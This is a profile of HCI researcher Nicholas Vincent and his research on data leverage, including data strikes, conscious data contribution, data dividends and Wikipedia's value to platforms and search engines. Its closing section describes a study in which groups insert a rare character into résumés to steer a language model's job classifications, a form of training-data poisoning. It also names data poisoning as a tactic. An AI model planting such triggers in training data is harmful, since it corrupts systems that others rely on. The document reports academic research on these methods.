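# Nicholas Vincent: career, research and public writing on data and AI

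## His career from Northwestern to Simon Fraser University, and his collaborators

Nicholas Vincent is an assistant professor in the School of Computing Science at Simon Fraser University (SFU) in British Columbia, Canada. His field is human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. Within it he studies the data behind artificial intelligence: how much AI systems depend on what ordinary people write, click and upload, and what those people could get in return. (He is not the Nicholas Vincent who writes about medieval England.)

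According to his biography at the SFU research lab ixLab, search engines, recommendation software and chatbots all depend on records of human activity. The people whose activity produces those records could therefore organize and bargain for a share of the profits or a say in how the systems are run.

Five terms recur throughout his work, and film ratings on a streaming service can illustrate them. *Data labor* is any activity that produces data useful to a computing system, whether or not the person intends it or gets paid. Rating a film and giving up on one after ten minutes both count. *Data leverage* is the power people gain over an organization because its technology depends on data they produce. In a *data strike*, a group of subscribers withholds or deletes its ratings to make the service's recommendations worse. In *conscious data contribution*, the group gives its ratings to a competitor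 of the service it wants to influence. A *data dividend* is a payment to the public for the value its data gives to AI systems.

Acheampong's interview on SFU's news pages, *Nicholas Vincent Wins ACM SIGCHI OUTSTANDING DISSERTATION AWARD*, quotes Vincent as saying that the bargaining power lies in people's "potential ability to withhold or redirect data". So a credible threat can be enough, as it can in an ordinary labor dispute. He describes dividends as one thing a group might use its leverage to win.

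### Los Angeles, Chicago and the doctorate

Vincent studied electrical engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, from 2012 to 2016. His CV lists four summer internships from those years, two at the network equipment maker Cisco and two at a US Navy systems command in San Diego. It also lists two workshop papers from 2015 that apply deep learning to brain scans. One, with Vincent as first author, was about detecting abnormally high blood flow in images from arterial spin labeling, a form of MRI that tracks blood by tagging it magnetically. The other was about what happens to brain tissue after an ischemic stroke, in which a blocked vessel cuts off the blood supply. He has not published on medical imaging since then.

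Vincent worked as a programmer at Cloudbakers, a Chicago company, for most of a year before beginning a PhD at Northwestern University in August 2017. The program, Technology and Social Behavior, awards a joint degree in computer science and communication. His adviser was Brent Hecht, who ran the People, Space, and Algorithms (PSA) research group.

He joined an existing line of work. Earlier in 2017, Hecht had published a study with Connor McMahon and Isaac Johnson on Wikipedia's relationship with Google. Vincent (2022) recounts in *Data Leverage* that they found people clicked on Google's results far less when the Wikipedia links were missing from the page. Meanwhile, the Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, was asking researchers to study how the encyclopedia and the rest of the web depend on each other. Vincent's first project in the group extended this question to Reddit and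 Stack Overflow, and the resulting paper won a best paper award in 2018 at CHI, the main conference in human-computer interaction. Northwestern University's *CS's Hecht, Vincent, & Johnson's Research Featured in New York Times Article*, from the same year, describes Vincent as a first-year student researching "algorithmic and economic dependencies" between free online content and major technologies, a subject he has largely stayed with since.

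During his doctorate, Vincent interned at two companies of the kind he was writing about. He worked in computational social science at Snap, the maker of Snapchat, from March to June 2020, and in the office of Microsoft's chief technology officer from April to August 2021. He also helped organize a California working group on data dividends from 2019 to 2022. In his thesis he thanks the community around RadicalxChange, a foundation that argues for collective bargaining over data, as "a huge inspiration".

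Vincent's CV lists his doctorate as ending in October 2022, but his thesis is dated December 2022. The difference is presumably the usual delay between finishing a doctorate and its formal award.

### The thesis

The plan in *Data Leverage* is first to measure what the public's data is worth to existing systems and make people aware of it, and then to find ways to turn that worth into bargaining power.

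Vincent writes that companies running AI systems know very well that they need human-made data, while the people who make it mostly have little idea. As long as that holds, he thinks negotiations are very unlikely to begin, because one side doesn't know it has anything to negotiate with. Measurement therefore comes first, but it isn't enough, because one person's records are worth little by themselves. Data gains its value in aggregate, when it reflects something about groups of people, so the second step has to involve coordination.

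Most of the chapters follow this plan. One measures Wikipedia's value to Reddit and Stack Overflow, and two measure the place of Wikipedia and other volunteer-made content in search results. Two more simulate collective action, first data strikes and then conscious data contribution, using a method from machine learning. A researcher can train a model without the data of a chosen share of users, then compare it with a model trained on everyone's data to estimate how much a strike of that size would hurt the operator. Another chapter gathers the possible tactics into one framework and adds *data poisoning*, which means manipulating data so that a system trained on it performs worse or differently. The next chapter simulates data dividends to see how equal the payments would be if people whose data had more impact received more money.

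No chapter of the thesis follows a real group that learned what its data was worth and then bargained with it. The idea that this knowledge leads people to organize is therefore a hypothesis, not a finding. Vincent seems aware of this, since the first item on his list of future work is software that would show people the effect of withholding or moving their data.

Vincent takes the idea of "data as labor" from economics, specifically from Imanol Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues. They argue that firms have treated data as capital, a by-product of people's activity, when they should see it as work that people continually supply. Vincent reasons that if data is labor, the people who supply it can put pressure on the owners of data-dependent capital much as workers have put pressure on employers.

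The thesis discusses two scholars who prefer other framings to data as labor. Salomé Viljoen classes data as labor among "propertarian" approaches, which treat data as something like property, and contrasts it with approaches built on human dignity. Jathan Sadowski regards data as a distinct form of capital, and wants to limit how much of it firms may hold and to build public infrastructure for managing it. Vincent doesn't try to settle the dispute, but hopes his empirical results will be useful whichever view prevails. That seems right for the measurement studies, since the number of Wikipedia links on a page of search results is the same under any theory of what data is. It is harder to defend for dividends, because paying people according to the value of their data already leans toward one side. He returned to the question in 2026 in *Are We Horses? Rethinking Data as Labor*, a paper with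 Tae Wan Kim.

The thesis also briefly discusses AI governance and alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the values people want them to have. Vincent suggests that the public could use data leverage as a brake, withholding or changing the data a system needs when it goes "off the rails". He offers a practical definition of responsible AI as a world in which such actions are easy and common enough that operators have to answer to the public. He acknowledges that this control is reactive and begins only after something has gone wrong.

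Northwestern's School of Communication gave the thesis its dissertation award in 2023. In 2024 it won an Outstanding Dissertation Award from SIGCHI, the human-computer interaction group of the Association for Computing Machinery, which, according to Acheampong, goes to at most five recent doctoral graduates a year worldwide. Vincent said the news prompted him to look back at his acknowledgments, where he had compared thanking people to the problem of valuing data and had declined to work out exactly how much each person had contributed.

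### The postdoctoral year and Pika

From 2022 to 2023 he held a postdoctoral position in the Department of Communication at the University of California, Davis. His advisers were Seth Frey at Davis and Amy X. Zhang, a computer scientist at the University of Washington. Both study how online communities govern themselves, and his published work with them shifts toward that topic.

The clearest example is *Pika*, a tool that Wang, Vincent and colleagues (2023) presented at CHI in 2024, with Zhang as senior author. Most online platforms give communities one form of government, in which administrators and moderators hold most of the power. A group that wants something different, such as a jury of members to approve changes, usually needs a programmer. An earlier system, PolicyKit, let communities write rules as code that the software enforced, but someone still had to know Python.

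Pika replaces the code with a web form. PolicyKit already separated *actions*, which are things members try to do, such as renaming a channel, from *procedures*, which decide whether an action goes through, such as picking a random jury and counting its votes. Pika builds on this separation by breaking both into a library of smaller components that users can combine without writing code. Pika then translates the result into Python, and PolicyKit runs it.

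To test Pika, the team asked 10 non-programmers with experience of running communities to write policies for two scenarios. Seven programmers did the same tasks in Pika and also coded one of the policies, chosen at random, directly in PolicyKit. The non-programmers using Pika were about 2.5 times as fast as the programmers writing code, and the programmers rated Pika significantly more usable than coding. The non-programmers could also express most of the policies they came up with themselves.

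That is good evidence that the form works for writing rules. However, the study had only seventeen participants and timed them writing rules in set exercises. It did not test whether communities govern themselves better with Pika, which would take much longer to find out. The work is fairly loosely connected to the thesis. Both concern a few people with technical control making decisions for many people without it, and in both Vincent looks for something the larger group can use.

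Vincent's work with Frey took longer to appear. With other researchers, they co-wrote a 2025 paper on how open-source AI projects assess and disclose risks.

### Simon Fraser University

Vincent joined Simon Fraser University in 2023. The university lists him as an assistant professor whose interests are human-computer interaction, responsible AI and human-centric machine learning. Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology program, lists him as a member of its working group on AI for food security.

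Much of Vincent's job is teaching beginners. Each fall from 2023 to 2025, he taught the introductory programming course to classes of 169 to about 200 students. He also taught a smaller upper-level course that drew on his research. It ran twice as "Human and Data-centered AI" and then, in fall 2025, as "Collective Action and Public Interest AI", with about 60 students. In spring 2026 he taught technical writing and research communication. As of March 2026, he reported directly supervising three master's students and co-supervising one doctoral student, and 27 undergraduates had done research projects with him since 2023.

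His largest grant is 175,000 Canadian dollars from NSERC, the Canadian federal agency that funds science and engineering, for "Empowering Data Creators to Advance Responsible Artificial Intelligence". He is the principal investigator, and the grant runs from 2024 to 2029. From 2023 to 2025, he was a co-investigator on a 60,000-dollar SFU grant for data sharing in the humanities. A Wikimedia grant of 49,450 US dollars for 2025 and 2026 funds his work with Hanlin Li on telling libraries, museums and humanities scholars what happens to the open data they share through Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database.

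Vincent has several affiliations besides his professorship. He is a research director at Metagov, a nonprofit whose projects include PolicyKit, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *a laboratory for digital governance*. The title is less exclusive than it sounds, since Metagov's *People* names eleven research directors. They include Frey and Zhang, so his postdoctoral connection with them has continued through Metagov. Julija Rukanskaitė, another Pika co-author, was a Metagov designer.

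At SFU he is an affiliate of the School of Public Policy and the Digital Democracies Institute. The institute dates from 2020, when Driver asked the university's Senate to approve it for a five-year term within the Faculty of Communication, Art and Technology (*Establishment of the Digital Democracies Institute*, 2020). Vincent writes on his homepage that he directs a group called padcomp and has ties to the Public AI Network, which advocates AI built and run as a public service. He has also advocated this in several papers.

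### The people he works with

Hecht is Vincent's most important collaborator, having co-authored 11 of the 23 peer-reviewed papers in Vincent's CV. These run from the Reddit and Stack Overflow study in 2018 to a 2024 paper on whether American Jews stand to lose disproportionately when AI companies train on written work without permission, and they include the search engine studies, both simulation papers and the data leverage framework. In *Curriculum Vitae*, which includes papers from as late as 2024, Hecht lists two current jobs. He is an associate professor at Northwestern and, since 2019, director of applied science at Microsoft, where he also became a partner in 2023. A Microsoft director is therefore a co-author of some of the most detailed research on how users could put pressure on technology companies.

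Isaac Johnson was the senior student when Vincent arrived, in the fourth year of a computer science PhD. According to Northwestern University, Johnson's main interest was geography, specifically how algorithms that choose a driving route or guess a user's location perform for different populations. He had worked on the original Google study, and he co-wrote the first two Wikipedia papers with Vincent, in 2018 and 2019. In 2023 they co-organized a workshop on whose knowledge online communities take seriously.

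Vincent has worked with Hanlin Li since 2019. They first shared first authorship on a study of "protest users", people who change how they use a technology because they object to the company behind it. That study looked at what people actually do, so it complements the simulations. In 2021 Li worked on the data leverage framework and a policy paper on data dividends, and in 2022 on a proposal for licenses that restrict how others may use an AI model. In 2023 she led a paper that maps the different kinds of data labor. In 2025 she, Vincent and Matthew Prewitt argued for *collective bargaining for information*, in which groups of data creators jointly negotiate the terms on which AI developers use their data.

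Stevie Chancellor had a smaller role, between 2021 and 2023. She co-wrote the framework and Li's paper on data labor. With Leah Ajmani, she and Vincent also studied what happens to Wikipedia's volunteer editors when the site restricts who may edit a page. Vincent's research had begun with Wikipedia, but his earlier work focused on the companies that use what the volunteers write.

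## Studies of existing platforms and users

Several of Vincent's studies look at real websites and people. They can show how much a company relied on other people's data at the time, but not what it would lose if those people acted together, because none of the studies follows a group that withdrew its data. Most of the figures are out of date, since they describe the web between 2016 and 2020, before chatbots were widely used.

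### Wikipedia links on Reddit and Stack Overflow

Reddit is a collection of discussion forums, called subreddits, where users vote posts up or down. Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site for programmers with a similar voting system. People on both sites link to Wikipedia. In the subreddit Today I Learned, many posts are just a Wikipedia link and a fact from the article.

In *Examining Wikipedia With a Broader Lens*, Vincent, Johnson and Hecht (2018) asked how valuable Wikipedia links were to Reddit and Stack Overflow. They sampled about a million Reddit posts from 2016 and about a million Stack Overflow posts from 2008 to 2017, and added about 40,000 more with Wikipedia links. They measured a post's value by its score (upvotes minus downvotes), its comments and, on Stack Overflow, its page views.

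Nobody can observe Reddit without Wikipedia, so the team compared the real site with hypothetical versions of it. For an upper bound on Wikipedia's value, they assumed that the posts with Wikipedia links would never have appeared, so the sites would have lost everything those posts earned. For a lower bound, they assumed that the same posts would have linked to another site, which credits Wikipedia only with what it adds over other sources.

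The lower bound is harder to estimate, because posts with Wikipedia links may differ from other posts in other ways. For example, they may be longer, and longer posts may do better anyway. To account for this, the team used propensity scores. A post's propensity score is the estimated probability that it contains a Wikipedia link, given features such as its length, its readability, the time of posting and the author's reputation. The team's main method was stratification, in which they sorted posts into bands with similar scores, estimated the effect of a link within each band and averaged the results. They also used matching, in which they paired each post that had a link with a post that had a similar score but no link, and compared how the two did. Matching led them to the same conclusions.

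They did this for Wikipedia links and again for links to other sites, comparing each with posts that had no links. On Reddit, a Wikipedia link added about 141 points to a post's score, and a link to another site added about 34. The difference between the unrounded figures, about 108, is the lower bound. The upper bound is 151, the average score of a post with a Wikipedia link. Other posts averaged 31, so on either assumption the posts with Wikipedia links scored four to five times as high. They also drew more than twice as many comments. On Stack Overflow, answers with Wikipedia links scored at least twice as high as others, but the team found no effect on comments.

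Subtracting one estimate from the other removes only the biases that affect both kinds of link equally. The published list of controls covers a post's author, style, structure and timing, but not its subreddit. Only 0.13% of Reddit posts linked to Wikipedia, yet it was the third most-linked site in the ten most popular subreddits. Some of the apparent effect may therefore come from the subreddits people posted in.

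The team converted attention into dollars by assuming that advertising revenue rises in proportion to page views. They estimated that Wikipedia brought Reddit between $114,500 and $124,200 in 2016, and Stack Overflow between $49,700 and $180,900 a year. They called this a "back-of-the-napkin" calculation, and for Reddit they had to infer page views from scores. The Reddit estimate is a modest sum to bargain with, at about 0.6% of the $19 million they assumed Reddit earned from advertising that year.

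Wikipedia got little in return. The team compared each linked article in the week before and the week after the post and found no significant gain in new editors from either site. Reddit posts led to roughly one extra edit for every two links, and Stack Overflow posts led to no measurable increase in edits. Page views rose significantly only for articles linked from Today I Learned, by about 13%.

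### The paradox of reuse

The *paradox of reuse* is that a free resource such as Wikipedia can lose the visitors and contributors it needs when its content is reused elsewhere. Dario Taraborelli, then head of research at the Wikimedia Foundation, raised the problem in 2015. If people read Wikipedia's text on other sites, fewer visit Wikipedia and fewer become editors. The articles then get worse, and eventually so do the sites that reuse them.

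Vincent, Johnson and Hecht suspected that something like this was happening on Reddit and Stack Overflow. They read 100 posts with Wikipedia links from each site and found that 79% of those on Reddit and 33% of those on Stack Overflow quoted or summarized the article, which gives readers less reason to click. The earlier Google study had found a stronger effect, in which boxes of Wikipedia text in search results reduced Wikipedia's own page views. Many Reddit readers would presumably never have looked for the article, so reuse there may only have kept Wikipedia from gaining views. The team offered this as a hypothesis and did not test it.

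A later study, *WikiReddit* (Gildersleve, Beers and colleagues, 2025), also found little increase in editing. It collected mentions of Wikipedia in about 336,000 Reddit posts and 10.3 million comments from 2020 to 2023. Views of a linked article were 45% higher on the day of the link than in the week before, but only 5 to 6% higher in the week after. Edits rose by less than half an edit on the day, then fell slightly below their earlier level. Views rose as much for links in comments as for links in posts, although posts presumably get more attention. Gildersleve and colleagues therefore think outside events probably caused much of the activity on both sites, in which case the 45% overstates the traffic Reddit sends to Wikipedia.

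Vincent returned to the paradox in *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*, a newsletter post written with Pham and published on February 16, 2026, which applies it to AI systems. The post starts with an apparent problem for the idea. AI developers train their models on text from Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, and both sites are losing people. Wikimedia has reported an 8% fall in human page views, and by late 2025 the number of questions on Stack Overflow had dropped by about 78% in a year. If AI models depend on these sites, they would be expected to get worse, yet they keep improving.

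They answer that people still produce useful knowledge, but the record now goes elsewhere. A programmer who solved a problem on Stack Overflow left an answer that anyone could read or copy, while one who fixes the same bug with an AI coding agent leaves a transcript on an AI company's servers. The company may train its next model on that transcript, which would still benefit other users.

Vincent and Pham argue that a company's AI model is a club good, meaning that many people can use it at once but the owner can shut them out. It looks like a public good as long as access is cheap. They call this a "quasi-enclosure", a term they take from Salomé Viljoen, because the company could raise its prices or withdraw the model at any time. In one of their scenarios, a company ends its $200 monthly plan and sells only $100,000 packages to managers who want to replace their workers.

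Vincent and Pham's version of the paradox is harder to refute than the original. In Taraborelli's version, those who reuse the material eventually suffer. AI developers so far have not, though Vincent and Pham allow that it may be too soon to tell. In their version, the danger is that the public loses control over access to the models, so better models are no evidence against it. The weak point is their suggestion that people may now be contributing more knowledge overall, which rests on an impression that people are building a lot of software with AI. They do not measure this.

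Wikimedia now also sells companies structured access to its content, which Vincent and Pham describe as a way for technology companies to support volunteers' work. But *Mining the commons*, an essay on Wikipedia and AI, argues that the foundation's deals with Microsoft, Meta and Amazon look close to enclosure.

### Wikipedia in search results

In the 2017 Google study, hiding Wikipedia links cut the share of searches that led to a click from 26% to 14%. But the experiment could not show how often Google displayed Wikipedia links. Vincent, Johnson and colleagues set out to measure that in *Measuring the Importance of User-Generated Content to Search Engines* (2019). In January 2018 they ran searches on desktop Google from 40 simulated US locations and saved the first page of results.

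They chose 10 to 20 queries in each of six categories. Two categories covered popular searches (trending and most popular), two covered searches that advertisers pay a lot for (insurance and loans), and two covered searches that could affect people's lives (medical and controversial topics). Their main measure was the *incidence rate*, the share of results pages on which a given site appears. If Wikipedia appears on eight out of ten pages, its rate is 80%, however many links each page has.

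Wikipedia's rate was 90% for controversial topics, 81% for trending searches and 77% for the most popular ones. It was lower for medical (45%), insurance (29%) and loan (25%) searches. Its average across the six categories was 58%, compared with 30% for Twitter, the next most common site. Including the Knowledge Panel, a box of facts beside the main results, raised Wikipedia's average to 69%.

The team also checked who had written the social media results. Of 345 different items, 95% were not user-generated content under a definition that requires creative work done outside professional routines. Most came from official company accounts. Among the sources they studied, Wikipedia was therefore the only one through which volunteers contributed much to Google's results.

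Vincent and colleagues concluded that, for these queries, Google depended on Wikipedia more than on any other website. Meier's *TWikiL* (2022), a paper describing a dataset of Wikipedia links on Twitter, misstates this finding as a claim that no other website depends on Wikipedia as much as Google does. Vincent's study couldn't have shown that, because it examined only Google.

A second audit added Bing, DuckDuckGo and mobile phones. *A Deeper Investigation of the Importance of Wikipedia Links* (Vincent and Hecht, 2020) used 432 queries: 100 very common, 282 trending and 50 medical. It is a preprint of work the pair published in full in 2021. Vincent dates the data collection to February 2020. The software recorded the position of every link, so the researchers could count how often a Wikipedia link was visible without scrolling.

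| Search engine and query type | Desktop: anywhere on page | Desktop: without scrolling | Mobile: anywhere on page | Mobile: without scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, common | 83% | 80% | 86% | 2% |
| Google, trending | 67% | 54% | 67% | 23% |
| Google, medical | 16% | 8% | 20% | 6% |
| Bing, common | 80% | 76% | 68% | 26% |
| Bing, trending | 72% | 60% | 56% | 22% |
| Bing, medical | 26% | 8% | 14% | 6% |
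| DuckDuckGo, common | 84% | 83% | 59% | 22% |
| DuckDuckGo, trending | 68% | 64% | 67% | 47% |
| DuckDuckGo, medical | 54% | 44% | 54% | 40% |

(For medical searches on Bing, the paper's text gives a desktop rate of 24% instead of 26%.)

The rates for common queries are less impressive than they look, because the top five were "facebook", "youtube", "amazon", "gmail" and "google", and most people who type those words just want to reach the site. On a desktop, they see some Wikipedia text in the Knowledge Panel on the way. A phone has no side column for the panel, which may be why Google's rate without scrolling falls from 80% on desktop to 2% on mobile. Trending searches are a better test because people usually make them to learn something. For these searches, Wikipedia appeared on 67 to 72% of desktop pages and 56 to 67% of mobile pages.

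The medical results suggest that search engines depend on Wikipedia partly by choice. Vincent and Hecht think Google and Bing may have decided to favor other sources of medical information, though Vincent notes in his thesis that users' past clicks could also explain the difference. If the companies did decide this, they can do without Wikipedia where they have a good substitute, which would weaken any leverage Wikipedia's editors have.

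Vincent also doubts that those editors would try to use it. Search engines reuse Wikipedia legally and in line with its goals, and they send it readers and potential editors. He sees Wikipedia mainly as a case where outsiders can measure what the public's data contributes, which is rarely possible with companies' private records of clicks and searches.

### The authors behind a training dataset

Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, examined BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books that researchers had used to train Google's BERT and OpenAI's early GPT models. They wrote a datasheet for it, a standard set of answers about what a dataset contains and where it came from. BookCorpus's creators had reported 11,038 books, but only 7,185 were unique. Romance made up about 26% of the collection. Hundreds of files contained notices restricting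 copying or sharing, and nobody had asked the authors for consent. When told about the dataset, one author said that "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book".

### People who protest against technology companies

In *How Do People Change Their Technology Use in Protest?* (2019), Hanlin Li, Vincent and colleagues asked American adults who use the internet whether they had stopped or changed their use of products from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google or Microsoft in protest. Survey companies recruited nationally representative samples of 463 people in 2017 and 398 in early 2019.

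In 2019, 30% of respondents said they were protesting against at least one of the five companies, and another 19% were interested in doing so. Facebook was the most common target, at 18% of respondents, followed by Apple at 12%, Amazon and Microsoft at 6% each, and Google at 5%.

Only 9% had reported protesting in 2017, but that is not directly comparable with the 2019 figure. The 2017 survey asked about stopping or greatly reducing use, while the 2019 survey asked about stopping or changing it, which would include someone who kept using Facebook with an ad blocker. Different companies also ran the two surveys. Li and colleagues advise caution but think the increase is too large for these differences to explain all of it.

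Protesters most often objected to companies profiting from user data (59 mentions) and to threats to privacy (57). Cost came next, with 43 mentions, so some respondents may have been looking for a lower price rather than protesting. Respondents reported 93 cases of giving up a company's products entirely. Among those who kept using a product, the most common tactics were ad blocking (41 cases), fake accounts or false information (27) and private browsing (24).

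Blocking ads mainly cuts a company's revenue, while leaving a service also deprives the company of new data, and false information can make its existing data less reliable. The survey did not measure these effects, but it did ask what made protesting difficult. The most common difficulty for active protesters was losing social connections, and a major obstacle for people who had not yet started was the lack of an alternative product.

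## Simulations of withheld, redirected and paid-for data

Vincent estimates what a group could achieve with its data by retraining a system with that data removed or added and comparing it with one trained on everyone's data. He scores each version on examples not used in training. He judges the change against a baseline, the score a company could reach with little or no data about its users.

### Data strikes against a film recommender

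Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, applied the method to a *recommender system*, software that predicts what a user will like from the past behavior of many users. The researchers used MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, because outsiders can't retrain Netflix's recommender. Their main dataset had 1 million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users, and a larger one had 20 million. Their recommender used singular value decomposition, a well-known technique that describes each user and each film with a short list of numbers learned from the ratings. It predicts a high rating when the two lists fit together well.

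As Vincent explains in his thesis, which includes the study as a chapter, the team counted a film as a *hit* if the user had given it at least four stars. They hid a fifth of the ratings at a time and had the recommender rank each user's hidden films. If a user had eight hits among those films, for example, the team counted how many of them the recommender ranked in the top eight. Their measure, *surfaced hits*, is the share of all users' hits that the recommender ranked this high.

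The measure distinguishes strikes from boycotts. Boycotters leave the service, so it surfaces no hits for them. Strikers keep using it but withhold their ratings, so they see films ranked by average rating, as a new user would. Both leave the recommender with less data to learn from when serving everyone else.

Suppose a hypothetical service has ten users with ten hits each. With everyone's ratings, it finds eight hits per user, or 80 in all. Without personalization, it would find seven per user, or 70. If three users strike, they drop to seven hits each, and the total falls to 77. The other seven users also get slightly worse recommendations. If they lose two hits between them, the total is 75, halfway between 80 and 70. If the three had boycotted instead, the service would also have lost their 21 hits, leaving 54.

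In the actual simulation, a strike by 30% of users on the smaller dataset also moved the score about halfway to unpersonalized results. But the score fell only from 77.4% to 76.7%, because personalization had added only about 1.4 points. A boycott of the same size cut it to 53.9%. Vincent and his co-authors argue that a small gap can be worth a lot, and cite evidence that personalization accounts for $1 billion in revenue at Netflix. Netflix is a different service with a different recommender, so an organizer can't use that figure to estimate what a 0.7-point drop would cost another company.

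The halfway figure also includes the strikers' own losses. If strikers are a random 30% of users, their loss of personalization accounts for about 30 of the 50 percentage points. The other 70% of users account for the remaining 20 points, so they lose a little under 30% of the benefit of personalization. On the larger dataset, a 30% strike moved the score only 37% of the way. By the same rough calculation, the other users lost about 10% of the benefit, even though the strike involved 41,400 people instead of about 1,800.

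The team also simulated strikes by people who shared a trait such as gender, age, occupation or favorite genre. Half of each group took part, so the team could measure the effect on the other half. When half of the women struck, surfaced hits fell by 0.38% for the remaining women and by 0.09% for the men. When half of the horror fans struck, the other horror fans lost more than six times as much as everyone else. The imbalance tended to be greater for groups with more unusual viewing habits, with a correlation of 0.55.

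Vincent suggests that such groups could challenge a recommender too large for a general strike to hurt much, because a service may not want to give all its horror fans poor recommendations. But the harm falls mostly on people like the strikers, who may be the people the strike is meant to help.

### Giving data to a competitor

*Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?* (Vincent and Hecht, 2021) simulates the opposite tactic, in which some of a large company's users give their data to a small competitor. The large company has everyone's data at the start, and the competitor has almost none. These users can also delete their data from the large company, but they don't have to, since both companies can use the same data.

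The pair tested this on four tasks: predicting film ratings, predicting which items people would interact with on Pinterest, sorting images into ten classes, and detecting toxic comments in Wikipedia discussions. Researchers score each task differently, so Vincent and Hecht defined *data leverage power* (DLP) to compare them:

DLP = (small company's score − baseline) / (large company's score − baseline)

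A DLP of 0 means the competitor is no better than the baseline, and 1 means it has caught up with the large company. In an example from the thesis, the baseline is 50% accuracy and the large company reaches 100%. If contributions bring the competitor to 70%, the DLP is 20/50, or 0.4. If the contributors also delete their data from the large company and its accuracy falls to 90%, the DLP is 20/40, or 0.5. For a strike with no contribution, DLP is the drop in the large company's score divided by the gap between its best score and the baseline, which here would be 10/50, or 0.2.

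The table shows how much participation each task needed when people contributed data without deleting any. Vincent and Hecht tested only participation rates of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, so the true thresholds may be somewhat lower.

| Task | DLP of 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest items | 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Film ratings | 5% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
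| Images | 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Toxic comments | 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |

With 20% participation, the competitor got at least 80% of the way from the baseline to the best score on every task. For images and comments, 20% participation means 20% of the data rather than 20% of the people, because those datasets don't record who contributed what.

The choice of baseline also matters. The baseline for toxic comments was the score with 1% of the data, which was already about 0.9 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. Reaching a DLP of 0.5 with 5% of the comments therefore meant closing half of a fairly small gap.

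The film and Pinterest figures measure how well the competitor serves people who contributed data. It can't personalize recommendations for someone it has no data about. When Vincent and Hecht tested it on a fixed set of users that included non-contributors, its DLP rose only linearly with participation. A competitor could therefore serve its first contributors well but serve newcomers poorly until they contribute their own data.

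A small group can do more by contributing data than by withholding it because data has diminishing returns. A recommender improves a lot with its first ratings and hardly at all with its ten-millionth. A group with 20% of the data can therefore greatly improve the recommender of a competitor that has almost none. If the same group strikes, the large company still has 80% of the data, and its recommender gets only slightly worse. In the simulations, when 30% of users contributed their data and also deleted it from the large company, the DLP was at most 0.05 higher than with contribution alone.

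Contribution needs a competitor that people want to support and data that the competitor can use. Vincent and his co-authors note in their data leverage framework that many services let users download some of their data, but that the usefulness of this data to other companies "remains to be seen".

### Dividing a data dividend

One way to divide a data dividend among the group that wins it is to pay people according to how much their data improves a system. The *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory, can be used to calculate this. It credits each contributor with the average value their data adds across all possible groups of contributors.

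Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a film service guesses correctly 50% of the time with no data, 70% with only Ana's ratings, 60% with only Ben's and 75% with both. If Ana joins first, she adds 20 points and Ben then adds 5. If Ben joins first, he adds 10 and Ana then adds 15. Averaging the two orders gives Ana 17.5 points and Ben 7.5. Dividing $4,000 in that proportion would give Ana $2,800 and Ben $1,200.

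A method that needs less computation measures only how much the system would lose if each person alone left. It gives Ana 15 points and Ben 5, a total of 20, although together they improved the system by 25. Neither gets credit for the missing 5 points, which come from what their ratings have in common.

In *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* (2019), Vincent, Yichun Li and colleagues estimated each record's effect on models for ten classification tasks, including predicting income and detecting spam. Retraining a model once for every record would have taken too long, so they used a mathematical shortcut called influence functions. The estimates were good for the simplest models but poor for a neural network, where their correlation with the effects of actually removing records was only 0.24.

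Some records make a system worse, so their value is negative, and whoever runs the dividend has to decide what to pay for them. The team found that this choice could greatly affect inequality, which they measured with the Gini index, where 0 means everyone gets the same and 100 means one person gets everything. Raising all the values until the lowest was zero produced nearly equal payments when each person had contributed one record. Paying nothing for harmful records, or paying for them as if they were helpful, pushed the index as high as about 80 on some tasks, compared with 39 for US incomes. On the income task, treating harmful records as helpful gave the median man 2.5 times as much as the median woman.

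These results complicate any plan to pay by merit. The method with the most equal results was almost the same as paying a flat amount per record, so there would be little reason to measure anything. The other methods can pay some people many times more than others because of a technical choice that few recipients would know about.

In his thesis, Vincent tried again with Beta Shapley, a variant that lets the organizer emphasize what a record adds to a small dataset or to a large one. He used artificial data and simulated paying 1,000 US households an average of $2,000 each. (The thesis gives the total as $200,000, but those payments would add up to $2 million.) This time he measured inequality with the Hoover index, the share of the money that would have to be redistributed to make all payments equal. For Ana and Ben, it is $800 out of $4,000, or 20%.

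Emphasizing large datasets made the payments more unequal. A single record adds little to a large dataset, so most values were close to zero and more of them were negative. Whether unequal payments would widen the gap between rich and poor depends on whose data is worth more. Vincent thinks it is more likely to be richer people's data, since computing systems often work less well for marginalized groups.

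He then grouped people into coalitions. The organizer valued each coalition's data as a whole, and the members split the payment equally. With a few large coalitions, payments stayed fairly equal even under the emphasis on large datasets. Coalitions also make it feasible to calculate exact Shapley values, which require a model for every possible combination of contributors. Ten coalitions have 1,024 combinations, while 1,000 separate people have 2 to the power of 1,000, far too many to try.

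Some of that equality comes from the rule that members share equally. If Ana and Ben formed a coalition, they would get $2,000 each, and Ana would be $800 worse off than on her own. Vincent assigned people to coalitions, so he didn't test whether someone like Ana would join one.

### Two groups acting on one system

In the strike and contribution simulations, only one group acted at a time. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), by Karan, Vincent, Karahalios and Hari Sundaram, tested what happens when two groups try to influence the same system without coordinating.

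In the main experiment, a small language model learned to sort 20,000 résumés into ten jobs. The members of each group inserted an unusual character after every 20 words of their résumés and labeled them with the group's chosen job, hoping the model would learn to associate the two. To see whether it had, the team added the character to 5,000 other résumés and counted how many the model assigned to that job.

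Success rates that were almost 100% for groups acting alone could fall to nearly 25% when another group was active. Conflict is unsurprising when both groups use the same character but want different jobs, but groups also interfered with each other when both their characters and their jobs differed. The software that breaks text into units for the model treated two rare characters as identical, so the model was trained on contradictory examples of what was effectively one signal. The groups had no obvious way to predict this. When the two characters were more common, a second group sometimes helped the first.

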